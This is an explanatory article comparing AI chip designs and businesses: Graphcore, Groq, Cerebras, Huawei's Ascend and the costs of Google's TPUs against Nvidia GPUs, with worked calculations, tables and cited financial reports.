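Streaming works only if the chip uses each weight many times before it fetches the next. Suppose the server memory supplies each GC200 with 25 gigabytes per second, about the speed of one DDR4 module. The chip's peak is roughly 250 trillion operations per second, so to reach it the chip must perform 10,000 operations per byte, which takes a batch of about 10,000 tokens with 16-bit weights. Each token enters a GPT-3 layer as 12,288 numbers. At two bytes per number, 10,000 tokens take up 246 megabytes, about a quarter of the chip's memory. The widest step inside the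 layer produces four times as many numbers, more than the chip can hold. Large models therefore forced Graphcore's users towards large batches, which were the hardest to fit in the chip's memory.

The cores also could not themselves fetch data from outside the chip. According to *Towards Neural Path Tracing in SRAM* (2023), by default all of them had to stop and synchronise before data could stream in or out. Programmers could instead set some cores aside to handle transfers while the rest kept computing.

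Graphcore did poorly against Nvidia's A100 in a 2021 round of the MLPerf training benchmark. ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Colossus Mk2 IPU at Hot Chips 33* argues that a newcomer has to be much better than Nvidia to get ahead, and Graphcore could not show that its chip was better at all.

### Graphcore's sale to SoftBank

Investors put nearly $700 million into Graphcore and valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. But a major deal with Microsoft fell through in 2022, according to Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024). Graphcore's revenue fell by 46% that year to $2.7 million, and it lost $204 million before tax. In 2023, US export controls forced it out of China, where it had hoped to grow (Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore*).

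The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024. It did not disclose the price, but the Financial Times reported that it was about $600 million, less than investors had put in. Employees with ordinary shares received nothing.

Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, blamed a lack of scale and capital. The company had grown to 500 people, while its competitors had tens of thousands. Former employees told Sifted that it had also made poor commercial and technical decisions. The staff shortage affected at least one customer, the Dutch cloud company HyperAI. In 2021 HyperAI had believed that Graphcore could beat Nvidia, but it switched to Nvidia after failing to get technical support from Graphcore, according to Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore*.

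### Groq and the compiler's timetable

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, founded Groq in 2016. Groq assumed that a neural network's calculations would follow an order known in advance, and that users would pay for fast answers. Its chip, which it later named the LPU (language processing unit), has no HBM and holds about 230 megabytes of memory on the chip itself.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, so it needs 70,000/230, or about 305, of these chips. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a consecutive part of the model, and a token passes through the chips one after another:

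1. The first chip reads its 230 megabytes of weights at 80 terabytes per second, which takes 2.9 microseconds, and multiplies as it reads.
2. It sends the result, only a few kilobytes, to the next chip, which does the same with its own weights.
3. After 305 chips, the token has taken about 0.9 milliseconds, plus the time for the transfers.

A single user could therefore receive at most about 1,100 tokens per second. An H100 can hold the same model in its HBM, but it takes 21 milliseconds to read 70 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it generates at most 48 tokens per second for one user. Eight H100s that split every layer would take at least 2.6 milliseconds per token, plus the time to combine their results.

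With so many transfers per token, small delays add up. If each transfer took one extra microsecond, each token would take about a third longer. On a GPU these delays are hard to predict, but Groq's compiler fixes the clock cycle of every calculation and transfer before the program starts. A chip can then send its results without checking whether the next chip is ready.

The design is expensive to run for few users. When this arrangement handles a single request, only one of the 305 chips works at a time, so an operator needs hundreds of simultaneous requests to keep them all busy. Each request also needs memory for its conversation. At 100 kilobytes per token, 305 conversations of 10,000 tokens each take up 305 gigabytes, which would require more than 1,300 additional chips. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need about 4,300 chips just to store them.

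Mixture-of-experts models fit Groq's assumption less well because the choice of sub-network depends on the token. That choice is unknown at compile time, so the compiler has to plan time for whichever ones the model might use.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire Ross and much of his team. Peake calls the deal an acquihire, a purchase made mainly for a company's staff. Former Groq engineers have since sued the company's board, alleging that it kept billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

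Nvidia turned the design into a product within a year. Its Groq 3 LPX rack was in full production by late August 2026, and Nvidia markets it for agents that write code or reason through problems, tasks in which delays are most noticeable (Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*). The rack still executes programs on a fixed schedule, according to Peddie (2026) in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*.

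The cloud company Nebius planned to install the racks next to Nvidia's Rubin GPUs in late 2026 (Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*). The GPUs make up for Groq's main weakness because they have enough memory for long conversations and enough arithmetic capacity to read long prompts. Amazon's Trainium3SR pairs two kinds of chip in a similar way. Groq itself now plans to use Nvidia's LPX racks, which are based on Groq's own design.

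### Cerebras and the whole wafer

Chip factories print many copies of a chip on a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras, which started work in 2016 and presented its first processor in 2019, leaves the copies joined and adds wires across the gaps where the factory would normally cut. This makes one square processor of about 46,000 square millimetres, more than 50 times the size of the largest ordinary chip.

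Cerebras assumed that models would outgrow any single chip and that splitting them across many chips would become the main difficulty. Its wafer-sized processor lets developers divide a model into fewer parts, and signals within the wafer travel over short wires that use far less energy than links between separate chips.

The obvious objection to a wafer-sized processor was that every wafer has defects. If there is one defect per 10 square centimetres on average, an ordinary chip of 8 square centimetres has a 45% chance (e^(−0.8)) of having no defects, and the manufacturer can discard the chips that do have them. A wafer-sized processor would have 46 defects on average, so its chance of having none is e^(−46), or about 1 in 10^20.

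Cerebras therefore designed the processor to work with defects. The third version, WSE-3, has 900,000 active cores of about 0.05 square millimetres each, so a defect typically disables only a tiny part of the wafer. Spare cores and connections route data around the faulty ones, so programmers can still write for a complete grid. If each of the 46 defects disables one core, the wafer loses about 0.005% of its cores. Cutress puts the share of usable wafers at 100% because the design works around defects. Adaptive Solutions had used spare processors in the same way on its CNAPS chips.

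The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its cores, with a combined bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. It has almost 1,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin, but less than a quarter of the memory capacity of Nvidia's B200.

Even a wafer had too little memory for the largest models. In 2021 Cerebras introduced a system that keeps the weights in a separate unit called MemoryX and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer stores the intermediate results and returns the gradients, which MemoryX uses to update the weights. Another unit, SwarmX, sends the same weights to as many as 192 wafers and adds up their gradients. Each wafer can process a whole layer, so developers need not split layers across chips. Each system cost a few million dollars.

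This approach works for training but is far too slow for generating text. At one terabit per second, roughly the speed Cerebras gave for the connection, the 350 gigabytes of GPT-3's 16-bit weights take 2.8 seconds to arrive. Training GPT-3 on a batch of a million tokens takes about 10^18 operations, which would take a machine 105 seconds at 10^16 operations per second, so the transfer hardly matters. But generating text requires all the weights for each token (a word or part of one), so a user would wait 2.8 seconds per token.

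For inference, Cerebras keeps the weights on the wafers. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fits on two. Reading every weight once takes 3.3 microseconds in total, so memory bandwidth is no longer the limit. Most of the time goes into moving results across the wafer and waiting for each layer to finish before the next can start. Larger models are still expensive to serve this way, because a trillion 8-bit weights take up 23 wafers, compared with six B200s.

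Cerebras also expected developers to train models in which most individual weights are zero. Its cores skip multiplications by zero, which the company advertised in 2021 as giving a tenfold speed-up. Mixture-of-experts models became common instead. These leave out whole sub-networks for each input, so GPUs and TPUs can skip that work too.

### OpenAI's contract and Cerebras's finances

In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, to be delivered in stages through 2028. Early press reports valued the contract at more than $10 billion. Cerebras has since sold shares to the public and signed deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft.

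Cerebras reports both standard revenue and a "core" figure, which excludes costs that it passes on to customers and the effect of warrants. Warrants are rights to buy Cerebras shares that the company gives its major customers, and accounting rules treat them as a discount. The table combines third-quarter 2026 results from Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

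| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Core revenue | $230.9 million | +70% |
| Standard revenue | $210.8 million | +55% |
| of which cloud and other services | $141.9 million | +265% |
| of which hardware | $68.9 million | −29% |
| Orders not yet fulfilled | $26 billion | – |

Cerebras is growing quickly but is still small compared with Nvidia, whose data-centre revenue in a similar quarter was more than 450 times as high. Cerebras expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, so its existing orders equal about 27 years of sales at the current rate. To fulfil them, it has to build systems and data-centre capacity much faster, and it is looking for ways to finance this.

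Cerebras depends heavily on OpenAI, which accounts for a significant part of its outstanding orders. Its total outstanding orders grew by only $1 billion between August and the end of the quarter. It expects its first revenue from Microsoft in early 2027. Some customers hold warrants and so gain if Cerebras's share price rises, which makes its sales weaker evidence of demand. The accounting cost of the warrants was $36.4 million in the third quarter, about 16% of core revenue.

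Cerebras is not yet profitable. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products and services, was 20%, compared with the 35.7% analysts had expected, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). With a margin this low, it is unclear whether wafer-scale computing is cheap enough to be a good business, even with strong demand.

### Why the outcomes differed

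Relying on on-chip memory cannot by itself explain Graphcore's failure, because Groq and Cerebras did the same. On paper, the GC200 was also well suited to fast inference. About 150 of them could hold 70 billion 16-bit weights and read them one chip after another in 3 milliseconds per token. A100s in the same arrangement would take 70 milliseconds. Waiting and exchanging data took up 40% of the IPU's cycles in Graphcore's own example, which would have reduced the GC200's lead but left most of it intact.

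Graphcore's mistake was to build its chip largely for training many different models. Training depends more on memory capacity than bandwidth, while generating text for a single user depends mostly on bandwidth. On-chip memory has high bandwidth but little capacity, so it is a poor choice for training large models and a good one for fast inference. Groq's chip has even less memory than Graphcore's and would have been worse for training, but Groq focused on inference.

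Selling inference as a service also reduced the software problem. Graphcore's customers had to adapt their programs to an unfamiliar chip and needed help that the company could not provide. Groq and Cerebras run models in their own data centres, so customers send in text and never program the chip. The companies' engineers adapt each model once for all customers. Cloud and other services now bring in two-thirds of Cerebras's revenue.

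Graphcore also never replaced the large customer it lost when the Microsoft deal failed. Cerebras had a large customer in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that accounted for 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024 and kept it in business until demand for fast inference grew. AnandTech's *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* attributes Graphcore's failure to insufficient funding. Lack of money probably explains the poor support and the absence of a new chip better than it explains the weak sales, which had already fallen to $2.7 million two years before the company was sold.

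Timing also mattered. Two months after Graphcore's sale, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Generating 20,000 tokens takes almost seven minutes at 50 tokens per second and 20 seconds at 1,000. Speed matters even more for agents, because each step often depends on the result of the one before.

The same demand has brought new money to Graphcore. SoftBank invested another $457 million in April 2026, Digital Today reports, and more may follow this year. Investors are also funding designs that try to get around the small capacity of on-chip memory. The British start-up Fractile, which plans to stack custom DRAM on top of its processors, raised $720 million in November 2026, more than Graphcore raised in total as an independent company. Fractile expects to deliver its first commercial chips in 2027, according to *Europe's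 AI chip moment* (Harold, 2026).

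## Huawei's Ascend

Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras could order chips from the world's best factories. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, lost that option about a year after it launched its first Ascend chip for training. That chip had twice the peak rate of Nvidia's best GPU at the time. The newest Ascend chip, the 950, has about a seventeenth of the peak rate of Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei compensates by joining many more chips into one system, but this takes more power, and Huawei struggles to make enough chips.

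### The Ascend 910 and its cube

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, made it on a 7-nanometre process. Each of its 32 cores has a matrix unit that Huawei calls a cube, because it contains 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiply-add units. The cube can multiply two 16 × 16 matrices in a single clock cycle, which takes one of the V100's Tensor Cores 64 cycles. At about a billion cycles per second, the chip's peak rate is

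**32 × 4,096 × 2 × 1 billion per second ≈ 262 trillion operations per second**

Huawei (2019) advertised 256 trillion in FP16 and 512 trillion with 8-bit integers, at up to 310 watts.

The cube uses each input number 16 times, compared with 4 for a Tensor Core and 128 for TPU v4's arrays, so its energy savings and its losses on small matrices both fall between theirs.

In Huawei's own tests on the ResNet-50 image network, one Ascend 910 trained only 9% faster than a V100, despite having twice the peak rate. The A100, which Nvidia released the following year, is a better comparison because TSMC also made it on a 7-nanometre process. The chip-analysis company TechInsights found that the Ascend 910 came within 20% of the A100's peak rate and reached about 90% of its MLPerf score on ResNet-50 when both systems used 512 chips. This suggests that Huawei could design a chip nearly as good as Nvidia's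 when both had similar manufacturing, although one image network is a narrow test.

### From TSMC to SMIC

The US government put Huawei on a list of restricted buyers in May 2019 (Fierce Electronics' *Huawei launches AI chip Ascend 910 for AI model training*). It extended the restrictions in 2020 to foreign factories that use American technology, and in 2022 it limited China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In December 2024 it restricted exports of HBM to China, the latest of the rules behind Huawei's current shortage.

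TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns. But the next Ascends, the 910B and 910C, still relied mostly on TSMC. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo, in violation of the export rules. These wafers supplied 2.9 million dies, the individual pieces of silicon that go into a chip. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the dies' combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s.

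The 910C joins two dies in one package, as Nvidia's Blackwell does. The Ascend 950 also has two dies, but Huawei reduced each from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI attributes the reduction to the move to SMIC, since large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has three defects per 10 square centimetres, a 665-square-millimetre die has a 14% chance of being free of defects, and a 400-square-millimetre die has a 30% chance. Ignoring waste at the edges, a wafer yields 14 good large dies or 53 good small ones, enough for 7 or 26 chips. The smaller dies provide 2.2 times as much working silicon per wafer. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, they would provide only 1.3 times as much, so Nvidia has less reason to make the same choice.

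The table compares each Ascend with Nvidia's leading chip of the time. The 910C's peak BF16 rate is half the 8-bit rate implied by Epoch AI's rating of 0.76 H100s.

| Chip | Year | Peak rate (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | 256 (FP16) | 32 | 1.2 | 310 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 (FP16) | 32 | 0.9 | 300 |
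| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 750 (BF16) | 128 | 3.2 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,500 (BF16) | 192 | 8 | 1,200 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 2,000 (FP4) | 144 | 4 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 35,000 (FP4, training) | 288 | 22 | – |

The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 1,500 trillion for its predecessor, and has 40% less silicon for logic. Huawei recovered the loss by adding 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles the rate for models that work at that lower precision, but Nvidia's chips also have this feature.

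Manufacturing directly explains part of the gap with Rubin. TSMC's process fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's. Rubin also has about twice the logic area, because TSMC can make very large dies with few defects. Together these differences give Rubin about four times as many transistors. Its peak rate is 17.5 times as high, so the remaining factor of about four comes from the design of the matrix units, clock speed, power and other differences. Some of that factor also depends on manufacturing, since newer transistors use less energy per switch.

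Huawei's gap with Nvidia is smaller in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI compares the two companies' chips by assuming a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much peak computation per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 CPUs that fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold the processors, in 48 servers with eight Ascends each, and the other four hold only network switches.

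Each server has seven switch chips, each with one link to each of 16 switch chips in the network racks. Those chips have 48 ports each, one per server. Data between any two servers therefore passes through only three switches, and the links can carry all the servers' traffic at full speed. Zuo and colleagues at Huawei report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that communication takes less than a microsecond longer.

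Copper cannot carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so the system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. In 2022 Nvidia announced a system that would have linked 256 H100s in a similar way, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the optical parts made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

The same SemiAnalysis researchers compared CloudMatrix 384 with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The table gives their ratios, with totals calculated from the chips' specifications.

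| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak rate in BF16 (quadrillion operations/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power | – | – | 4.1 |
| Peak operations per watt | – | – | 0.4 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has more computing power than Nvidia's system, but Nvidia's does about 2.5 times as much computation per watt. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2.3 times, although 4.1 divided by 1.7 is closer to 2.5. Two of Nvidia's racks would exceed CloudMatrix 384's peak rate with half the power, but they would not form a single linked group.

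Peak rates do not show whether software can use so many chips together, so Zuo and colleagues tested the system on DeepSeek-R1. This mixture-of-experts model has 671 billion weights and sends each token through 8 of the 256 sub-networks, or experts, in a layer. Huawei put one expert, or an extra copy of one, on each of 320 dies, so that no die had to run several in turn. DeepSeek's own service used groups of 144 Nvidia H800s, with three experts on each GPU. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links.

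Each Ascend 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with 1,850 for an H800 in DeepSeek's service. Huawei emphasises tokens per unit of peak computation, on which the Ascend leads by more because its peak is lower. But text generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is nearly the same for both chips, at 3.2 terabytes per second for the Ascend and 3.35 for the H800. Per unit of bandwidth, the Ascend generated about 10% more tokens. Even this small lead is uncertain, because Huawei ran a controlled test and DeepSeek's figure came from a live service with varied requests. The result does show that the network let hundreds of weak chips work together with little loss of speed. When Huawei cut the time allowed per token from 50 milliseconds to 15, throughput fell to 538 tokens per second per chip.

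Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can no longer give every chip full-speed access to every other chip. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the system, so distant chips share connections. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the bandwidth between distant parts of the system, which makes its real performance hard to predict.

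### Memory and factory output

Linking more chips only helps if Huawei can make enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, which count chips by their peak 8-bit rate relative to an H100. By that measure, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. That puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty.

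HBM is a tighter limit than SMIC's output. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung delivered 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the 2024 restrictions and their enforcement. A 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stock in 2026, and breaks down that year's production by the source of the memory:

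| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR is Huawei's way around the shortage. It has the same computing dies as the 950DT but probably uses memory similar to that in phones and laptops, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. Huawei intends it for processing prompts, which involves many operations per byte read from memory. In FP4, a weight takes half a byte, and each token needs two operations per weight. By the roofline formula, the 950PR reaches its peak rate when about 310 tokens share the same weights, compared with 125 for the 950DT. A long prompt easily supplies that many, unless the model spreads its tokens over many experts.

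This specialisation accounts for half of Huawei's 2026 units. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis researchers expected fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 because they considered slower memory unsuitable for serving large models at scale. Their estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was close.

Chinese factories are expanding HBM production quickly, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips in September 2026, but still describes Huawei as unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

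### Horinger and DeepSeek

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The two Epoch AI researchers counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They also looked for signs that each building was running, such as moving fans, and used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were inside.

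One estimate is that a Chinese site has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, or about 1,500 watts per chip including servers and networking, and its cost at $6.4 billion. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity at full power would cost about $150 million, just over 2% of the construction cost. Poor efficiency is therefore affordable where power is plentiful. The SemiAnalysis researchers likewise argue that China is short of silicon, not electricity.

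Outside customers also run large services on the new chips. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests in a two-hour sample averaged 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second.

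The wait is short largely because the service caches intermediate results and reuses them for later requests that begin with the same text. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), 97.2% of the input was already in the cache, which left about 2,800 new tokens per request. At the reported 26,000 new tokens per second per chip, one 950DT could process those in about a tenth of a second, but would need almost four seconds for the full 98,000-token input.

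Training on Ascends has been harder, mainly because Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascends, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since said it pretrained a model with 505 billion weights entirely on 910Bs (Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026)). OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance* reports that a team that included Huawei also used 910Cs for the later training stages of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Large training runs are therefore possible on Ascends, at least with Huawei's engineers involved.

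DeepSeek still plans to use its next Ascends only for inference. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the timing depends on how fast Huawei can make them. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

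## Anthropic's TPU purchases and the cost of custom chips against GPUs

Many of Huawei's customers use Ascends because export controls keep them from buying Nvidia's best chips. Anthropic buys those chips but has also committed more money to Google's TPUs than any other known outside customer. One set of published estimates implies that training on an Ironwood TPU rented from Google costs about 36% less than doing the same work on Nvidia's GB300, if software uses both chips equally well. How well software uses each chip affects this comparison much more than the cost of designing the chip does.

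### From a million TPUs to the prospectus

In October 2025 Anthropic and Google announced a deal for up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) report in *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis report, that Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood TPUs in finished racks for about $10 billion from Broadcom, the American chip company that helps Google design TPUs. They estimate that Anthropic will pay $42 billion to rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. Broadcom has since disclosed about $21 billion of orders from Anthropic.

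The deal was large compared with Google's earlier TPU output. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Broadcom shipped about 1 million TPUs in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024, but most were small chips. In peak 8-bit throughput, the 2024 shipments equalled roughly 730,000 H100s, while a million Ironwoods equal about 2.3 million H100s.

In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed that it would supply Anthropic with roughly 3.5 gigawatts of additional TPU capacity from 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*). That would power about 3.5 million Ironwood chips at the first deal's ratio of about a kilowatt per chip, although newer chips may draw more power. Anthropic called the deal "our most significant compute commitment to date" and said its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion.

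Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for a public share offering. The prospectus gives the first detailed figures for the company's TPU commitments. The table shows how firm each stage of those commitments is.

| Date | Commitment | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TPUs bought from Broadcom and rented from Google | Up to 1 million chips | Announced by both companies; the split is an estimate |
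| By December 2025 | Orders placed with Broadcom | About $21 billion | Disclosed by Broadcom |
| April 2026 | TPU capacity from 2027 | About 3.5 gigawatts | Disclosed by Broadcom |
| October 2026 | Five-year TPU lease | $125.2 billion | In the prospectus |
| October 2026 | More TPU capacity, 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | Anthropic's estimate, outside its table of obligations |
| November 2026 | Spending with Google Cloud to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Binding minimum in the amended prospectus |

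The rows partly describe the same hardware, so they can't be added together. The Google Cloud minimum may also cover services other than TPUs. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts that minimum at about $114.5 billion in the October version. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it generally has to pay the difference, and it can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the average at $16.5 billion a year. Google has to deliver the capacity before it receives the money.

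Broadcom also offers to finance the lease by letting Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter (Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.56. That would cancel a 36% price advantage over a GPU paid for in cash, before allowing for the value of paying later. Anthropic does not expect to issue any notes before its share offering, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

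Other companies' plans are less certain. Oracle plans to rent out TPUs through its cloud, but the plan does not yet show how many customers want them. Reports that OpenAI will buy TPUs are weaker evidence than a contract in a securities filing. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues also named Meta, xAI and the start-up SSI as prospective customers.

### Who gets paid for a GPU and for a TPU

Nvidia buys the parts for its GPUs from TSMC and the memory makers, and supplies most of the rest of the rack itself, including the CPUs, switches and network cards. Patel and colleagues estimate its gross margin at about 75%. At that margin, Nvidia charges $400 for hardware that costs $100 to make.

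Google designs the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom helps turn it into a chip that TSMC can manufacture. Taiwan's MediaTek is a second design partner. TSMC and the memory makers do much the same work for a TPU as for a GPU, so most of the saving has to come from the designers' margins. Broadcom earns a high margin on the TPU itself, but Google avoids paying Nvidia's margin on the other parts of the system.

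Broadcom's exact margin on TPUs is not public. If it were 50%, hardware that cost $100 to make would cost Google $200. Google could resell it for $300, keep $100, and still charge a quarter less than Nvidia. Google only has to undercut Nvidia to win customers, so it has no reason to pass on the whole saving. Broadcom can keep its margin because replacing a design partner takes time and risks delaying the next chip, though MediaTek gives Google some leverage over Broadcom.

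Epoch AI's cost estimates show how much these margins matter. The Nvidia figures are what customers pay, while the TPU figures are probably what Google pays Broadcom, because Epoch AI bases them on Broadcom's results. The last column divides each chip's cost by its computing capacity.

| Chip | Cost | H100-equivalents per chip | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,100 |
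| TPU v4 | $3,400 | 0.14 | $24,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| TPU v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | $13,000 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

TPU v4 cost 36% less than the A100 for the same peak rate, and TPU v5p about half as much as the H100. Trillium costs less than a fifth as much as the H100, but this exaggerates its advantage, because it has only two stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the first H100s had five. Per stack, Trillium costs about $2,000 and the H100 $5,000. For work limited by memory, the H100 therefore costs closer to 2.5 times as much as Trillium than 6 times.

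At a margin of 75%, Nvidia would spend $6,250 to make an H100 and keep $18,750. The H100 costs about $20,600 more than Trillium per H100-equivalent, and Nvidia's margin accounts for roughly nine-tenths of that difference. The margin also pays for Nvidia's chip designers and CUDA, so not all of it is profit. Google has to pay its own designers and programmers too, but the $4,100 for Trillium excludes that cost.

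### Ironwood against Blackwell

A chip's price is only part of its total cost of ownership. Anthropic pays about $25,000 for each Ironwood it buys in a finished rack, but about $70,000 over five years for each one it rents, based on Patel and colleagues' estimate of $1.60 per hour.

They also estimate that an Ironwood costs Google 44% less per hour than a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system. Anthropic's rent is about 30% below the cost of a GB200 and 41% below that of a GB300. These percentages imply the hourly costs in the table. The other two columns divide those costs by the number of BF16 operations a chip completes at two levels of utilisation, which is the share of the peak rate that real work achieves.

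| | Cost per hour | Per quadrillion operations/s at 30% utilisation | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, cost to Google | $1.28 | $1.85 | $1.39 |
| Ironwood, rent paid by Anthropic | $1.60 | $2.31 | $1.73 |
| GB200 | $2.29 | $3.05 | $2.29 |
| GB300 | $2.71 | $3.62 | $2.71 |

An Ironwood costs Google about $1.01 less per hour than a GB200. On these figures, Google keeps $0.32 of that difference as its margin on the rental, and Anthropic saves the other $0.69.

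SemiAnalysis concludes that Anthropic pays 52% less for the same amount of training on TPUs than it would on the GB300. This figure is based on 40% utilisation for the TPU and 30% for the GPU. At equal utilisation, the saving falls to 36% against the GB300 and 24% against the older GB200.

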